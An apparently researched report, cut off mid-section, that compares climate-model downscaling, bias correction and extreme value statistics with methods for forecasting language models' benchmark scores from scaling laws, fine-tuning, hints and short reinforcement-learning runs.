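Quantile mapping can pass the usual tests even when it makes no physical sense. Maraun, Shepherd and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Towards process-informed bias correction of climate change simulations* with a deliberately absurd example, using simulated temperatures in the Southern Ocean to produce winter rainfall in central Europe. The "corrected" rainfall looked reasonable even in the years they had left out of the fit.

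The test does not reliably separate sensible corrections from bad ones, because a climate model does not reproduce the weather of particular dates. Researchers can compare only the long-run distributions, and quantile mapping makes these match whatever the input. Any difference that remains in the test years depends on how much the real and simulated climates changed between the two periods, which is largely chance.

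Correction also cannot fix a wrong atmospheric circulation. One climate model that Maraun and colleagues examined put the path of Atlantic storms in the wrong place, so its heaviest winter rain in western Europe fell about 20 degrees of latitude too far south. These made-up rainfall figures, in millimetres a day, show what can happen when researchers correct such a model.

| | South | Middle | North |
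|---|---|---|---|
| Observations, past | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Model, past | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Correction factor | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| Model, future | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Model, future, corrected | 0.75 | 5 | 4 |

In the uncorrected model, the storms move north and the heaviest rain moves with them, from the south to the middle. After correction, the heaviest rain instead moves south, from the north to the middle. The correction reproduces the past perfectly but reverses the direction of the future change. The real example had the same error. A second climate model, which had a more accurate storm path, kept its northward shift after correction.

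Maraun and colleagues still think bias correction is useful, but they recommend first rejecting climate models that simulate the relevant processes badly. They also recommend testing properties that the correction does not force to match observations, such as the length of dry spells, or whether heavy rain in Peru falls in El Niño years, when the tropical Pacific is unusually warm.

### Testing the methods on a known future

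Nobody has observations from the 2090s, but researchers can use a simulation in their place. They call this a perfect-model test. The name does not mean that the model is accurate, only that the researchers treat its output as the truth. A team at a US government laboratory, the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, does it as follows:

1. Run a climate model with a fine grid, about 25 kilometres across, for 1979 to 2008 and for 2086 to 2095. This output plays the part of the real weather.
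2. Average the output onto a grid of about 200 kilometres. This plays the part of an ordinary global model.
3. Fit the downscaling method to the fine and coarse versions of the past.
4. Apply it to the coarse version of the future and compare the result with the fine version.

The team published its first results in 2016, from a test of a method related to quantile mapping on daily high temperatures in and around the United States. In two simulated futures, highs over land were about 5.0°C and 7.2°C warmer than in the past, and the method's average errors were 18.5% and 38.6% larger than in the past. Downscaling was still worthwhile, because it removed 30 to 40% of the coarse model's error in the future, compared with about half in the past, according to *Some Pitfalls in Statistical Downscaling of Future Climate* (Lanzante, Dixon and colleagues, 2018).

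Errors varied widely by place around these averages. In much of the central United States, they grew by less than 10% even in the warmer future, while on the coast around Miami they were more than five times as large as in the past. Iowa warmed by about 3°C more than southeastern Florida in that simulation, yet its errors grew by less than 15%. The amount of climate change in a place is therefore a poor predictor of whether a fitted relation will fail there.

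Lanzante and colleagues then looked for the causes. They tested quantile mapping on the raw temperatures and on temperatures with the warming subtracted. The table shows the skill scores for both tests at two places. Higher scores are better.

| Place and month | Version of quantile mapping | Skill in the past | Skill in the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixmile Bend, Florida, July | Raw temperatures | 42.8 | 5.1 |
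| Sixmile Bend, Florida, July | Warming subtracted first | 39.9 | 42.1 |
| Carbondale, Colorado, May | Raw temperatures | 29.0 | 71.2 |
| Carbondale, Colorado, May | Warming subtracted first | 21.8 | 24.7 |

At Sixmile Bend, the coarse grid cell covers both land and sea, so its temperatures are lower and vary less than those on land. By the 2090s, most of the cell's July highs were above any in the training period. The raw method gave them all the same correction and made them much too hot, as in the numerical example above. Subtracting the warming before applying the correction solved the problem.

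At Carbondale, the same fix made the results worse. In the past, snow covered the ground on many May days, and on those days the fine model was often about 10°C colder than the coarse one. By the 2090s there was no snow in May. Subtracting the warming moved the future days back into the temperature range where snow had mattered most, so the mapping cooled them as if the snow were still there.

Tests on past data gave almost no warning of the failure in Florida, because the two versions had similar scores there. They also could not have shown which version to use at each place. The perfect-model test could, but it was easy in one respect, because its fine and coarse data came from the same simulation and so differed only in resolution. A real climate model also has errors in its winds, clouds and oceans, which could cause other failures.

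### Neural networks for downscaling

More flexible methods still depend on stationarity. González-Abad and colleagues adapted the Spanish network to records from several thousand weather stations. In the test years, 2011 to 2020, networks that started from the existing network were about as accurate as networks trained from scratch.

They then trained each kind of network ten times with different random starting values and projected changes in extreme temperatures and rainfall for 2071 to 2100. The projections varied most among the networks trained from scratch. Networks that reproduce the past equally well can therefore give different projections of the future, much like the alternative scaling-law fits that Mlodozeniec and Frei found.

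Starting from the existing network reduced this disagreement. It also reduced errors when station records were scarce, especially when the researchers removed 90% of the data. But closer agreement does not show that the projections are more accurate, because all the adapted networks inherit the same relations and may share the same mistakes. The study used one climate model and one high-emissions scenario, and had no known future to check the projections against.

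All versions also underestimated the heaviest rainfall in a separate test in Catalonia. This is a familiar weakness of networks that learn to give a single best estimate, and it resembles the failure of simple regression in the VALUE comparison.

### From model size to a score in two steps

AI researchers have a similar problem when they want to know how a planned model will score on a benchmark. The two-step method uses loss on the task as the link between model size and score:

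1. Train a series of small models. Measure each one's accuracy on the benchmark and its loss on the correct answers.
2. Fit a scaling law that predicts this task loss from model size and data, or from compute.
3. Fit a curve that converts task loss into accuracy.
4. Put the planned model's size and data into the scaling law, and put the resulting loss into the curve.

The curve in the third step is usually S-shaped:

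accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k × (L − L0)))

- L is the task loss.
- b is the accuracy expected from guessing.
- a is the gap between guessing and the highest accuracy that the curve allows.
- L0 is the loss at the middle of the curve.
- k determines how steep the curve is.

For example, on a four-option test with b = 25%, a = 70 percentage points, L0 = 1 and k = 5, a loss of 1.0 gives an accuracy of 60%. If the first step gets the loss wrong by 0.05, the forecast will be 56% or 64%. Near the top of the curve, at a loss of 0.4, the same error only moves the forecast between 91% and 92%. The method is most sensitive to errors in the loss when scores are rising fastest, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

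Three projects from 2024 established the approach. Meta used it to forecast how the largest model in its open Llama 3 family would score on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. That model used about 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small models behind the scaling law, and the forecast was only slightly too low. But Meta fitted the S-curve to both the small models and its older Llama 2 models, which had used much more compute, so the second step required much less extrapolation than the first.

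Gadre and colleagues predicted task scores from general loss on held-out text instead of loss on the task. They predicted the loss of two larger models from experiments that used 300 times less compute. Even when they averaged error across a set of tasks, predicting it required larger experiments, which used 20 times less compute than the two models.

Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of small models with about 1% of the compute used to train the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four multiple-choice tasks, the forecasts for both target models were within two percentage points of the actual scores. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points, often because scores on those tasks were noisier.

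### The forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI had already forecast a task score in a single step before it released GPT-4 in 2023. The task was HumanEval, a set of programming problems on which a computer checks whether each program works. The company took a subset of the problems and fitted a power law to smaller models:

−(average of log pass rate) = A / C^k

The pass rate is how often a model's attempts at a problem succeed, C is training compute, and A and k are constants. The smaller models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI recorded the forecast before training ended, and it was accurate.

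The forecast was for an average over problems. OpenAI noted that results on an individual problem could get worse with scale even though the average improved smoothly (cited in Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*).

OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 reversed an earlier trend on a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether someone was right to take a bet given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 got essentially every question right. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted a further decline.

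OpenAI's two examples do not show how often such forecasts succeed, because the company chose which results to publish. Programming may also be unusually well suited to forecasting, since sampling many attempts reveals small improvements that a single attempt would miss.

### How predictable are task scores?

In a more systematic study of the tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used, Lourie and colleagues found smooth, predictable improvement on only 39%. They also showed that the choice of held-out text can change which training data seem better.

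Two of the text collections used to train the models were C4, a set of web pages, and RedPajama, a broader mixture. How the two compared depended on which text the researchers used to measure loss, even though the models and their scores stayed the same. On HellaSwag, models trained on either collection had the same relation between loss and score when loss was measured on C4, but C4 looked much better when it was measured on computer code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, RedPajama looked better with loss measured on C4, and C4 looked better with loss measured on code.

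Small differences in the test can also change how scores trend with scale. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and highlighted three whose trends differed between the studies. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell with scale in one study and followed a clean trend in the other. The studies differed in several details, including the number of answer options.

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, are more optimistic. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and argued that the two-step method adds an unnecessary source of error. They predict accuracy directly from compute:

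−log(Q) = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If Q is 0.50 and α is 0.2, ten times as much compute raises Q to 0.65, and another factor of ten raises it to 0.76.

They fitted the formula to runs with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times more. Its average error was 2.0% of the score, compared with 6.4% for a two-step method with an S-curve and 6.7% for one with a straight line. A more flexible direct formula fitted the smaller runs more closely than the simple one but predicted the larger runs slightly worse, with an error of 2.7%.

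The 2.0% figure probably does not apply equally to all kinds of task. The same paper lists errors for twelve benchmarks, with an average of 4.7%. The average error was 1.9% on the six multiple-choice benchmarks and 7.5% on the other six, which include programming and maths word problems. The largest error was 13.4%, on a programming benchmark.

Hu and colleagues use the network described earlier instead of a fixed formula. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves. About 90% of the improvement came from using a flexible network and the model's own earlier scores, and the rest came from the model's losses on individual tokens. The network also correctly predicted which of two training runs would end with the higher score in 76.6% of cases, compared with 63.7% for S-curves.

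The table compares the forecasting tests. The distances are not strictly comparable, because some studies used several small models and others used the early part of a single run.

| Forecast | What the forecaster needs | How far ahead, in compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagia and colleagues | A ladder of small models | About 100 times the whole ladder | Within 2 points on four tasks; average error of 6.9 points on four others |
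| OpenAI, for GPT-4 | Smaller models trained in the same way | At least 1,000 times | Accurate for average performance on a subset of HumanEval |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Smaller models trained in the same way | Up to 6.7 times | Average error of 2.0% of the score, or 4.7% across all twelve benchmarks |
| Hu and colleagues | The first 20% of the training run | Up to 5 times | Average error of 1.99 points |

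These results are compatible with the 39% figure, partly because Lourie and colleagues measured predictability differently. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They classed S-shaped improvement as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, but an S-curve can fit such scores once enough of the curve is visible.

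The choice of tasks and models also matters. Krajewski and colleagues chose twelve popular benchmarks, used one training recipe, and fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least five points above guessing. When they trained models on C4 alone, the formula still worked for eight benchmarks, but the models' scores on programming and maths were no better than chance. They say that their claims depend on the data mixture and that forecasts are reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks.

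A small average error can also hide tasks that are forecast poorly. The network of Hu and colleagues was off by only 0.5 points on HellaSwag but by 5.3 points on BoolQ. Always predicting the average BoolQ score from the training data would have been off by 7.0 points, so the network was not much better. On SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, this crude method was off by only 2.4 points because the scores hardly varied, so an error of two points is impressive only on tasks where scores vary by much more.

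Developers can often forecast a somewhat larger model's score on a familiar benchmark if they train it the same way as smaller models that already do better than guessing. The evidence is much weaker for an unfamiliar task, a new mix of data or a model with thousands of times more compute. Almost all the evidence comes from models that had not gone through post-training.

### What AI forecasters could borrow

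No source cited here applies climate science's tests of downscaling to AI forecasts, so the suggestions below are the report's own. The most useful is probably the perfect-model test, in which researchers would take finished models with known training data and scores and forecast the later models' scores using only the earlier ones.

The models held out for testing should differ from those used for fitting in the ways that future models will, for example by having newer training data, a different design or much more reinforcement learning. Holding out only the largest model in a series trained the same way would not be enough, because that is like testing a downscaling method on a few left-out years from the past. Researchers could divide the error on the new kind of model by the error on held-out models of the old kind. A ratio of 1 would mean that the fitted relation holds as well for the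 new kind of model as for the old.

Hu and colleagues have already published results that give such a ratio. The S-curves' errors were about four times as large on two unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar models. The climate team's ratios averaged about 1.2 and 1.4, though the ratio near Miami was above 5. These quantities are too different to compare strictly, but a factor of four shows that success within one family is weak evidence of success on the next.

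AI developers can record a forecast before training, as OpenAI did for HumanEval, and check it within months, whereas climate scientists must wait until the 2090s to check their projections for that decade. The AI forecasts would be more informative if companies also published the failures and chose the tasks before seeing any results.

Predictors should also be chosen to suit the task, especially when the training data change, as the reversals on CoQA show. A developer who wants to forecast programming ability under a new data mix should probably measure loss on working solutions to programming problems, not on web pages. Within one training recipe, the choice may hardly matter. Krajewski and colleagues compared several measures, including loss and the probability of the correct answer, and all tracked accuracy closely.

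The developer must also be able to forecast a good predictor. Hu and colleagues used each model's true future loss as the input to the S-curves, much as the VALUE test used nearly perfect inputs. This is a fair test of the second step alone, but in practice the developer would also have to predict the loss, and the errors of both steps would combine.

The warning about atmospheric circulation also applies to predicting task scores. A fitted curve can correct a steady error, such as forecasts that were three points too low for each of the last few models, but it can't correct for small models failing for a different reason than large ones. If the small models can't follow the answer format, their scores contain little information about how much a larger model will know, just as simulated rainfall contains little information about future rain in Scotland if the climate model puts storms in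 the wrong place.

Forecasters could also report where their method fails. For AI, they could list the errors for each task and note whether the forecast goes beyond the losses used to fit the curve. At Sixmile Bend, a similar note would have shown that most of the future temperatures were outside the training range. It would not have revealed the problem at Carbondale, where the subtraction moved future days back into the training range.

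Uncertainty ranges would help too. Krajewski and colleagues do not give any for their forecasts. Hu and colleagues give ranges that should have contained 80% of the results, and they contained 77.6%, which is close. But that figure is an average over many tasks, and the ranges could be far too narrow for some of them. A company that sells a programming assistant needs to know the error on programming tasks, just as a planner in Miami needs to know the error for the coast.

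## Regional climate models and small-scale task experiments

A fitted relation can fail when conditions change, as it did in Colorado once the May snow disappeared. Researchers in both fields can instead generate the missing detail rather than fit a curve to it. A regional climate model calculates the snow from heat and moisture, and a small language model with some extra training can show an ability that would otherwise appear only in larger models. No source cited here compares the two approaches, so the parallel is this report's own.

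### A finer model of one region

Dynamical downscaling uses a regional climate model, which applies the same physical laws as a global model but covers only one part of the world, such as Europe. A global model provides the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure along the region's edges, as well as the sea surface temperature, typically every six hours of simulated time. The regional model blends the edge values into its outermost cells and calculates the weather inside. Information usually flows only one way, so a storm in the regional model cannot change the winds in the global one.

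Halving the grid spacing takes about eight times as much computing, because there are twice as many cells in each horizontal direction and the time steps have to be half as long. The computing requirements in the table follow from this rule.

| Model | Typical grid spacing | Cost for the same area and period | Thunderstorms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 100 km | 1 | Estimated from cell averages |
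| Regional | 12 km | About 600 | Estimated from cell averages |
| Kilometre-scale regional | 3 km | About 37,000 | Larger ones simulated directly |

Climate scientists call any improvement a regional model makes over the global model "added value". Mountains are an obvious place to look for it because a 100 km grid flattens the Alps into a broad hump. Giorgi and colleagues reported in 2016 that both global models and 12 km regional models projected less summer rain over the wider Alpine area. But the regional models projected more rain on the highest ground, where a warmer, moister surface causes more showers. A finer grid can therefore reverse the direction of a projected change, although the reversal alone does not show that the new direction is right.

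Comparisons with measured rainfall provide better evidence. In 2021, Ban and colleagues published a test of many regional models over the Alps and their surroundings. On average, the 12 km models underestimated heavy hourly rain in summer by about 40%, and the 3 km models by about 3%. The models received reanalysis data at their edges, so the test shows how well they simulate rain when the surrounding weather is nearly right.

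Resolution can also change the projected trend. In 2014, Kendon and colleagues compared a 1.5 km model of the southern United Kingdom with a 12 km model. Both projected heavier hourly rain in winter, when most rain comes from large weather systems. Only the finer model projected a clear increase in intense summer downpours, which come from thunderstorms that the 12 km model could not simulate directly.

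### What the regional model inherits and leaves out

A regional model takes the conditions at its edges from a global model, so it inherits errors such as a misplaced Atlantic storm track. It can correct how a mountain range alters a storm, but it has little influence on how many storms enter the region.

Regional models can also add errors. In *Large discrepancies in summer climate change over Europe as projected by global and regional climate models* (2020), Boé, Somot and colleagues compared European regional models with the global models that drove them. The regional models projected less summer drying and less warming by the end of the century, with warming lower by more than a degree in large areas.

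Part of the reason was that many of the regional models kept aerosol pollution constant, while the global models included its expected fall, which lets more sunlight reach the ground. Schwingshackl and colleagues had found in 2019 that most European regional models also left out an effect of carbon dioxide on plants. When there is more carbon dioxide in the air, plants open the pores in their leaves less, so they release less water and cool the land less.

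The coarser models may therefore predict average summer warming in Europe better, while the finer ones are better for heavy rain in an Alpine valley. A planner who needs both projections cannot rely only on the model with the smallest grid cells.

### Kilometre-scale models of the whole planet

A model with a fine grid covering the whole planet has no edges, and the storms it simulates can influence the large-scale winds. Researchers could therefore use it to test Shaw and Stevens's argument that small-scale processes shape regional climate through the circulation.

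In 2025, the European project nextGEMS described 30-year simulations by two global models with grid spacings of about 10 km, which is fine enough to represent many coastlines and mountain ranges but still coarse for thunderstorms. The same year, Klocke and colleagues presented a global model with a 1.25 km grid. It simulated about 146 days in each day of computing on most of JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer.

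At that speed, 30 years of climate would take about 75 days. Deser and colleagues measured internal variability using 40 runs from 2000 to 2060, which would take more than 16 years to repeat at this speed. A climate centre therefore has to choose between detail and the number of runs, and one very detailed run cannot show how much of a regional trend is chance. Even these models need approximate formulas for small clouds, raindrops and turbulence.

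### Fine-tuning as an early signal

Language models pose a different problem, since a small model may show no sign of the ability a developer wants to forecast. Du and colleagues found that some scores stay no better than guessing until the loss falls below a threshold. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict this threshold using only models that had not reached it.

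They fine-tuned small models on the task itself. This moved the threshold to a higher loss, so that weaker models began to succeed, and more training examples moved it further. They described the scores with this formula:

score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

- L is the pretraining loss.
- D is the number of fine-tuning examples.
- E(D) is the loss at which the score starts to rise after fine-tuning on D examples.
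- A is how fast the score then rises, and B is the score before that.

The threshold followed E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants. The researchers fitted this curve and extended it back to the few examples in a prompt to predict the loss at which a model without fine-tuning would start to succeed.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to saved versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. The predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tasks. They then removed the best of the small models to test how early the method still worked. It could predict ahead by a factor of 4.3 in compute on MMLU, 3.9 on GSM8K's maths word problems, 2.3 on a grammar test and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

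A tolerance of 0.1 is generous. Under the loss equation from Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens would need between six and seven times the compute to lower its loss by 0.1. An error just inside the tolerance could be larger than the gap in loss being forecast. Some of the predictions were much more accurate than the tolerance required, but a developer who needs to know which of the next two models will have an ability would want a stricter test.

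Meta's Llama 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a hard programming benchmark. After fine-tuning them, Snell and colleagues used the method to predict that a model trained in the same way would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a Llama 2 model that large, so nobody could check the forecast.

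It is also unclear why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change inside the model or reveal an ability that is already there. Agents that have to combine many skills may benefit less from examples of a single task.

### Easier versions of the same test

Another way to get a signal from weak models is to help them. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, showed models part of a worked solution, either cut off early or with some of its words hidden. They also let a stronger model influence each token of the answer. The hint level, H, measures the amount of help, and H = 0 is the original test.

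The Delphi models scored close to zero on GSM8K until training compute reached about 10^22 FLOPs. When half the words of the solution were visible, models with less than a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%. More help acted much like more compute, so the researchers could fit one S-shaped curve to both:

score = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^−(p × C + q × H + r))

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and "low" and "high" are the curve's limits. The full formula also sets a minimum score. With made-up values of p = 1.5 and q = 6, raising H by 0.25 has the same effect as multiplying training compute by ten.

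Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23 FLOPs, using hints from a stronger model and only Delphi models trained with up to 10^20 FLOPs. The forecast was within three points of the actual score, 25.9%, while a standard curve fitted to the same small models missed by 13 points. Across several model families and harder tests, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

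This forecast spans a thousandfold increase in compute, compared with about fourfold in Snell's. But the two studies forecast different things, and the thousandfold result covers only one large model on one benchmark. Hints also require worked solutions or a model already much better at the task. Developers can easily get these for school maths, but not for a problem that no person or model has solved.

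### Following an expert's solution

A model that cannot solve a problem may still assign high probability to the correct next step. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* uses this to measure progress before benchmark scores improve. The candidate model reads a solution by an expert, either a person or a stronger model, and assigns probabilities to each next token without having to write an answer.

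The researchers calculate ten measures from these probabilities, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's five most likely tokens. They combine each measure with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as giving rare tokens more weight, to get 80 proxy metrics. A developer then uses known benchmark results to choose the most informative metrics.

In the first test, a combination of these metrics ranked 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks. The rank correlation with their actual scores averaged 0.81 on benchmarks left out of the fit, compared with 0.54 for the best single metric and 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. The fit included results from many of the same models on the other benchmarks, which made the test easier.

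The second test was to predict which of 25 text collections would produce the best model with 1 billion parameters. A single proxy metric, measured on tiny models trained with about 1/100,000 of the target's compute, put more than 85% of the pairs of collections in the right order. Doing as well with the small models' benchmark scores would have taken about 10,000 times as much compute. The metric is valuable for choosing training data, although the benchmarks were fairly easy multiple-choice tests and the target model was itself small.

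In the third test, the researchers followed one model with 7 billion parameters during pretraining. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps and forecast ten benchmark scores at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training.

| Basis of the forecast | Average error (points) | Error on MMLU | Error on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy metrics | 2.4 | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| Loss on web text | 5.9 | 3.6 | 8.6 |
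| Compute | 5.5 | 5.8 | 0.0 |

Proxy metrics had the smallest error on only five of the ten benchmarks, but they avoided the largest misses, such as the errors of more than ten points in forecasts from loss or compute. Each entry comes from one forecast for one model, so some of the very small errors are probably luck. The tests did not cover agents or open-ended writing.

### Forecasting reinforcement learning from short runs

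These experiments mostly concern pretraining. For reinforcement learning, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted this curve to a model's progress:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

- R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after C hours of computing on one AI chip (GPU-hours).
- R0 is the share before reinforcement learning, and A is the eventual ceiling.
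- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B determines how steeply the curve rises.

Researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and tested it on 1,000 similar problems left out of training. They fitted a curve to the results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued training to 100,000. The curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the actual score levelled off near 65%. That difference is smaller than the variation between three repeated runs of the same method, whose fitted ceilings differed by up to 1.5 points. A power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 100%.

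The forecast covered only a doubling of compute, and the first half of the run had already used 50,000 GPU-hours. Much shorter runs may be a poor guide to the ceiling. For example, two hypothetical runs both have B = 1, but one has a possible gain of 40 points and Cmid = 5,000, while the other has a possible gain of 80 points and Cmid = 11,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours both have gained about 7 points, and after 2,000 they have gained 11 and 12. After 100,000 GPU-hours the gains are 38 and 72.

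Small details of the method can change the ceiling too. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% in one set of experiments just by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. They also found that methods that look better early can end up worse, so a short run with one method is a poor guide to a long run with another.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts on a wider range of tasks. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, either on maths alone or on maths and programming, and then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Forecasts were reliable for maths but less so for programming and planning. The S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute had fitted the first 200 steps about equally well, but the curve gave better forecasts for the mixed training, which was levelling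 off, and the line gave better ones for maths alone.

One of their fits shows how uncertain a ceiling can be. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the mixed training raised the score from 29.4% to 36.7% by step 200. From the same scores, the researchers estimated a ceiling of 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps, leaving room for either about 12 more points of improvement or about one.

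Training on one subject can also improve another ability in one model and weaken it in a different model. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, maths training lowered the Qwen model's score on a test of software tool use from 30.9% to 22.7%. Training on the same maths problems raised a Gemma model's score from 43.3% to 52.6%. A developer who tracked only maths would have missed both changes.

A broader test suggests that Khatri's success was not typical. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well curve-fitting methods and language models could predict the rest of a real training run from its first fifth. Their skill score is 0 for a forecast that repeats the last value and 1 for a perfect forecast. On loss curves, the best curve-fitting method scored 0.62 and the best language model 0.66. On reinforcement learning, they scored only 0.13 and 0.43. The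 language models could also read the run's settings and program code, which gave them an advantage. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

Reinforcement learning may be harder to forecast because a model learns from its own attempts, so its training data change as it improves. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary reinforcement learning environments. Good forecasts are still possible for a stable method on a familiar kind of problem, as Khatri and colleagues showed.

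The pretrained model also helps predict what reinforcement learning will add. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on records of human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For the same amount of reinforcement learning, models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles, and the rank correlation had an absolute value between 0.93 and 0.99. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed a similar pattern in maths.

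The nearly equal losses of GPT-4o and o3 do not contradict this, because Shen and colleagues compared models after equal amounts of reinforcement learning with the same method.

Before reinforcement learning, researchers can use a little compute to give the pretrained model many attempts at each problem. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that the share of problems the model solves at least once may indicate whether reinforcement learning will help. This is plausible because a model that never succeeds has no successful attempts to learn from.

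### Known physics and real samples

A regional model's main advantage is that its physics also applies to conditions nobody has observed. It can simulate a warm May without snow because melting and evaporation still follow the same laws. This advantage is greatest for processes that the grid resolves, such as air rising over a mountain. It is smaller for small clouds or soil moisture, where modellers still use approximate formulas, and there is no advantage for processes they left out.

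Unlike a regional climate model, a small training run doesn't require anyone to write down equations for the process being studied, such as how arithmetic or programming develops. The small model learns from real text with the same kind of algorithm as the large one. The climate equivalent would be a miniature planet with a real atmosphere. Researchers can discover that fine-tuning reveals an ability early without knowing why, but they have no known law for predicting how far the result extends. Snell's method failed when the small models were too weak, and the researchers could find this out only because the larger models already existed.

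Small-scale experiments can also mislead if they test too few training settings. Lourie and colleagues trained models with between 4 and 268 million parameters and varied settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than larger ones. The researchers could not see a scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but the law was accurate when they tried 256.

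At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would include at least one good combination 28% of the time at the smaller size and 73% of the time at the larger. A developer who tries only a few settings could mistake poor tuning of the small models for an effect of scale.

Forecasts from small experiments can also inherit errors, much as a regional model inherits a misplaced storm track from a global model. Snell's method predicts the loss at which an ability appears, so any error in the separate loss forecast carries over to the ability forecast. None of these methods can find an ability that nobody thought to test, because each needs a set of questions, worked solutions or graded tasks.

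The missing aerosols in European regional models suggest that, before trusting a small experiment, AI developers should list everything that will change in the large model and check whether the experiment includes it. If the large model will get a new data mix and ten times as much reinforcement learning, a fine-tuned small model trained on the old mix leaves out two of the main causes of change, even if its curve fits closely.

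## Forecasting extremes and rare model behaviour

The methods described so far mostly forecast averages, such as a region's usual rainfall or the share of questions a model answers correctly. City planners and AI developers also worry about events too rare to appear in their data, such as a heatwave far hotter than any on record or a dangerous answer a model gives once in a million conversations. Researchers in both fields use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate how likely such events are.

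### Why the mean says little about the tail

Suppose a place's summer temperatures follow a normal distribution, and a summer is extreme if its temperature is more than three standard deviations above the old mean.

| Change in the climate | Chance of an extreme summer | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.135% | 1 |
| Spread 10% larger, same mean | 0.32% | 2.4 times |
| Mean one standard deviation higher, spread 10% smaller | 1.3% | 10 times |
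| Mean one standard deviation higher, same spread | 2.28% | 17 times |
| Mean one standard deviation higher, spread 10% larger | 3.5% | 26 times |

A forecaster who knows the new mean exactly, but knows the spread only to within 10%, could therefore predict that extreme summers will become anywhere from 10 to 26 times as likely. The same shift in the mean has a larger effect on rarer events, making a summer beyond five standard deviations about 110 times as likely. These figures are also based on a normal distribution, but real tails can be thinner or fatter.

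### How extreme value theory works

Extreme value theory makes no assumption about ordinary days. Researchers divide a record into blocks, usually years, and keep only the highest value in each. Under fairly general conditions, the maxima of large blocks approximately follow the generalized extreme value distribution:

chance that a year's maximum is at most x = exp(−(1 + ξ × (x − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ))

- μ is the location, which moves the whole distribution up or down.
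- σ is the scale, which sets how much the maxima vary.
- ξ is the shape, which determines the tail. If it is negative, no value can exceed μ − σ/ξ. If it is zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/σ)), the Gumbel distribution, which has no upper limit. If it is positive, very large values are more likely still.

The return period of a level x is 1 divided by the chance that a year's maximum exceeds x. An event with a 1% chance each year has a return period of 100 years, although it could happen two years in a row.

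The next table shows how much the shape matters, for a made-up place with a location of 30°C and a scale of 1.7°C.

| Shape | Level exceeded once in 10 years | Level exceeded once in 1,000 years | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 32.5°C | 34.0°C | 34.3°C |
| −0.2 | 33.1°C | 36.4°C | 38.5°C |
| 0 | 33.8°C | 41.7°C | None |

The 10-year levels of these distributions differ by only 1.3°C, so a few decades of data are hardly enough to tell them apart, but the 1,000-year levels differ by almost 8°C. *Estimating changes in temperature extremes from millennial scale climate simulations* (2015) likewise reports that moderate changes in shape hardly affect return periods below ten years but strongly affect very long ones.

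Researchers can also keep every value above a high threshold and fit a related formula, the generalized Pareto distribution. This method can use several events from one year, but the threshold must be chosen carefully. Sherman, Huybers and Tziperman (2023) explain in *On the attribution of weather events to climate change* that a threshold set too low includes values to which the theory does not apply, while one set too high leaves too few points for a stable fit.

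### A heatwave above the fitted limit

Attribution studies estimate how climate change has altered the odds of an extreme event. They usually let the location depend on global mean temperature:

μ = μ0 + α × T

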